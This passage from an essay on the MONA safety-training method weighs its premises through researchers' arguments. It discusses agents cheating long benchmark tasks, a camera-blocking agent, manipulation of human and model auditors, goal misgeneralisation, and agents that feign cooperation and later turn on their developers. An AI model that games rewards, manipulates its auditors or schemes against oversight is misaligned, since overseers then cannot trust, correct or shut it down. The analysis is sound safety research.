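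Lindner would use the longest step that is still safe, but he told Filan that developers may be able to argue that steps up to some length are safe, while only tests suggest that somewhat longer ones are. Developers would then have to decide how far to trust the tests. That decision is hardest, and matters most, for highly capable agents, because they could do more in an hour than their tests revealed.

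*SWE-Marathon* reports that several attempts to cheat on its long tasks took more than 30 or 40 steps, including an attack through a build script in a task to rewrite the Kubernetes software in Rust. Agents had hours to look for shortcuts, and the complicated checking systems gave them more places to look. At least one agent attempted to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, though no exploit earned a reward. This supports MONA's focus on long plans. But the benchmark counts each small action as a step, while a developer who scores only the finished project treats all 40 actions as one step.

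Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that limiting an agent to short steps protects the people who judge those steps from manipulation. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) analyses a version of the idea that he learned from Holden Karnofsky. The agent thinks in a sealed environment and proposes one action at a time. Auditors score some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training uses only those scores. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to manipulate its auditors into giving high scores. Its explanations would be clear at first, but they would gradually become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors couldn't check them.

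Byrnes still considers this much less bad than an agent that manipulates people into helping it escape. He also finds it plausible that proposals that only look better than they are won't lead to catastrophe. That seems right if each proposal is small, but it is less reassuring if the proposal is a new payroll system or if thousands of copies of the agent have learned the same trick.

Even if these hacks are easier to catch, the overseer still has to detect them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that after noticing a hack, the developer must also find a correction that doesn't break the agent, be able to switch the agent off and replace it, and do all this before serious harm occurs. MONA makes detection unnecessary for some multi-step hacks, but the overseer depends on it as much as before for single-step hacks.

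Tests have found single-step hacks against both human and model judges. Hurried people accepted wrong answers that came with convincing arguments, and a strong model judge rewarded useless refusals. A model can read a long step in full, so using one as the judge may allow longer steps than a person could review. A person is probably the better judge of a short step when the harm is one that someone in their job would recognise. The claim that single-step hacks are generally milder is inferred from how little an agent can do in one step, and it weakens as agents do more per step.

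### Premise 5: the policy pursues only what training rewarded

MONA's theorem concerns the incentives that training creates, but the trained network may have learned goals that only happened to coincide with high approval. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The renewals agent might learn to pursue renewals for their own sake, because doing so in training led to emails that the account manager liked. If the firm later gives it access to the billing system, it might renew contracts without asking the clients.

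Byrnes explains how such a goal could develop even under perfectly myopic training. To predict an auditor's score, an agent needs to know what the auditor expects to happen, and those expectations are somewhat connected to what will happen. An agent that cares about the future may therefore score well now. Training would discourage it from sacrificing its next score for a later benefit, but strengthens its long-term goals as long as they agree with that score. The goals and the score may first conflict in a situation unlike any in training, and a capable agent might then succeed at its first attempt to pursue the goals instead, before anyone could correct it.

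An agent can also plan within a single step. Under the scheme Byrnes describes, it might think for five hours, out of sight, before proposing to send one email. Training would reward whatever thinking led to a better proposal, such as setting subgoals, inventing new strategies and predicting how the auditor will react. The agent could use the same abilities to make its email the first move in a long and harmful plan. Limiting the agent to very brief thinking would ease this worry, but Byrnes doubts that it could then do much useful work.

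Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking, and probably wouldn't in a generally intelligent system. Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that it will. So few people defend the strict premise that myopic training produces short-sighted thinking, and the disagreement is about how much its failure matters.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways an agent could become dangerous. In the first, it might seek a little power during training without anyone noticing, earn a higher reward for it, and gradually become bolder. Byrnes thinks MONA solves this problem. In the second, the agent might behave perfectly throughout training and then turn on its developers because of a goal it acquired along the way. Byrnes thinks this remains a massive problem, while Karnofsky considers it noticeably less likely than the first if developers train on approval. If Karnofsky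 is right, MONA removes the larger risk. But if the second problem is as serious as Byrnes thinks, developers also need a way to change an agent's motives directly, and he doesn't see how MONA makes that easier.

Byrnes later took a stronger position in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He argues that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. These reward functions depend only on behaviour, and ordinary approval of an email is an example. He expects the same result in language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from RL.

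Some researchers expect training to produce agents that seek reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this is plausible because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, and that several related goals are plausible for the same reason. An agent that wanted only approval of its current step would suit MONA, because it would have no reason to prepare a later hack, but one that wanted as much approval as possible over its lifetime might try to gain control of its overseer. Both could behave identically in training, provided the preparations never reduced immediate approval.

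*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis about real systems, but if it holds, it would be a problem for MONA, because developers who want a generally useful agent have good reason to train it on many kinds of task.

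The closest experimental evidence comes from Camera Dropbox, where a network that started out blocking the camera stopped doing so when trained with MONA. Training can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, at least in the small world where it trains. The experiment didn't test the agent in a new world, where a wrongly generalised goal would become apparent.

Neither human raters nor model evaluators can infer an agent's goals from the actions they approve. A model evaluator can read all of the agent's written reasoning and compare thousands of cases, while a human rater can read far less. But if approval from either depends on that reasoning, the agent gains an incentive to write reasoning that looks innocent.

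### Premise 6: the agent remains useful

An agent that avoids hacking only by doing nothing would satisfy the other premises. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA agents won't learn strategies that are excellent but incomprehensible. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which they say would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA because the move's advantages surprised human experts.

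Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the move is a poor example. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a blunder. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp some of its point. Filan suspects that a strong amateur would have rated the move low, while a top professional in 2016 might have rated it high. He thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples. A person may see nothing good in such a move until several of their own natural replies have failed. Even then, looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see its value, in a game that lasts about 200.

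If Filan is right, a MONA agent with a horizon of ten moves might learn many of these openings. This would be safe in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But in a company, an agent with a horizon long enough to discover a brilliant ten-step plan could also discover a hack that takes ten steps.

MONA's supporters hope that an agent trained on approval can surpass its overseer, because judging an idea is easier than inventing it. Lindner said he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of himself. He expects an agent trained on such judgments to become a much better researcher than he is, especially if the judges are also better researchers than he is. He hopes MONA can produce agents good enough to automate safety research with much less risk, but he doesn't claim it can match the best that outcome-based RL might achieve with a well-specified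 reward.

Ngo saw Go as evidence for the opposite view. AlphaGo's developers only needed a short program that recognised a win. He estimated that training the system to that level would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

Filan proposed an experiment that could help settle the question. Researchers would start with a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. They would use the program's estimate of each position as the approval signal, train a new player with MONA, and measure how much stronger it became. In another version, the overseer would look a few moves ahead before judging. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though Filan warned that the training would need a lot of computing power.

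With a horizon of one move, the new player chooses the move that leads to the position the amateur program rates highest. Under MONA's theory, this is at least as good as the amateur's own play if the estimates are accurate, but the theory does not predict how much better. The researchers could then use the improved player as the next overseer and repeat the process. That would probably produce a very strong player, but it is a standard RL method called policy iteration. After enough rounds, the approval would reflect whatever wins, and a person might no longer understand it.

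Byrnes thinks a MONA agent could lose so much capability that it couldn't do anything significant. He asks the reader to imagine believing, with each email they write, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email. Someone in that position wouldn't care whether the recipient replied, and would care about the project only as far as the boss would.

Auditing is difficult partly because it requires context. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper the steel in its bolts. The question may be vital, but an auditor can't know this without understanding the metallurgy and the design so far. Byrnes argues that the auditor must be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones as the only one that advances the project. An audit that thorough could take as much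 work as repeating the project.

An agent's requests for information are also hard to judge. For example, an agent might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of the legal limit for a laser. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is unsure, so training rewards requests that seem useful to her instead of those that would resolve the agent's confusion.

These drawbacks are real, but Byrnes probably overstates them for language models. An auditor would have to find one good proposal among a million only if the agent had no better way to choose. A model that has learned engineering from human writing may make sensible proposals from the start, and then the auditor mainly has to avoid marking them down. She may also be able to approve some proposals without proof that they are needed, as managers do with small purchases. Byrnes limits his criticism to future systems that learn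 more like brains, and says that the AI of 2023 might have lost nothing or even benefited.

MONA did improve true performance in two of its experiments, because ordinary RL was learning hacks. Lindner also reported that rewarding good first steps helped agents explore from better positions, but he thought that collecting approval would probably take more resources than the simpler training saved. Heath's 2026 experiment doesn't show how large the loss is, because its agents trained too briefly to learn the task.

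Other methods also give up some performance for safety. A quantiliser, for instance, might aim for the 90th percentile of possible results, on the theory that the very highest scores probably come from hacks. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory between quantilisers and MONA, and wanted someone to compare them in practice. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to know which percentile is safe.

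In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most harmful hacks. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since each leaves behind whatever it misses.

Shah's answer to the capability problem was to make the overseer stronger than the agent. A person with several AI assistants might judge better than a person alone, so an agent could become superhuman while remaining less capable than its overseer. But he accepted that if the agent overtakes its overseer, developers shouldn't expect myopic training to generalise much better than ordinary RL, if at all. This limit is important because an overseer is most likely to miss hacks by an agent more capable than she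 is.

Model evaluators have the advantage on this premise, because they can read an entire design history before judging one email about bolts, and do so for every step. Developers are already moving away from human judgments of individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, finds that nearly all the work it covers on step-by-step feedback is meant to avoid human labels for each step, using scores from models or labels derived from outcomes instead. Both methods make long tasks practical to supervise, but they also make the overseer more likely to know what succeeds without knowing why, and to make the same mistake at every step.
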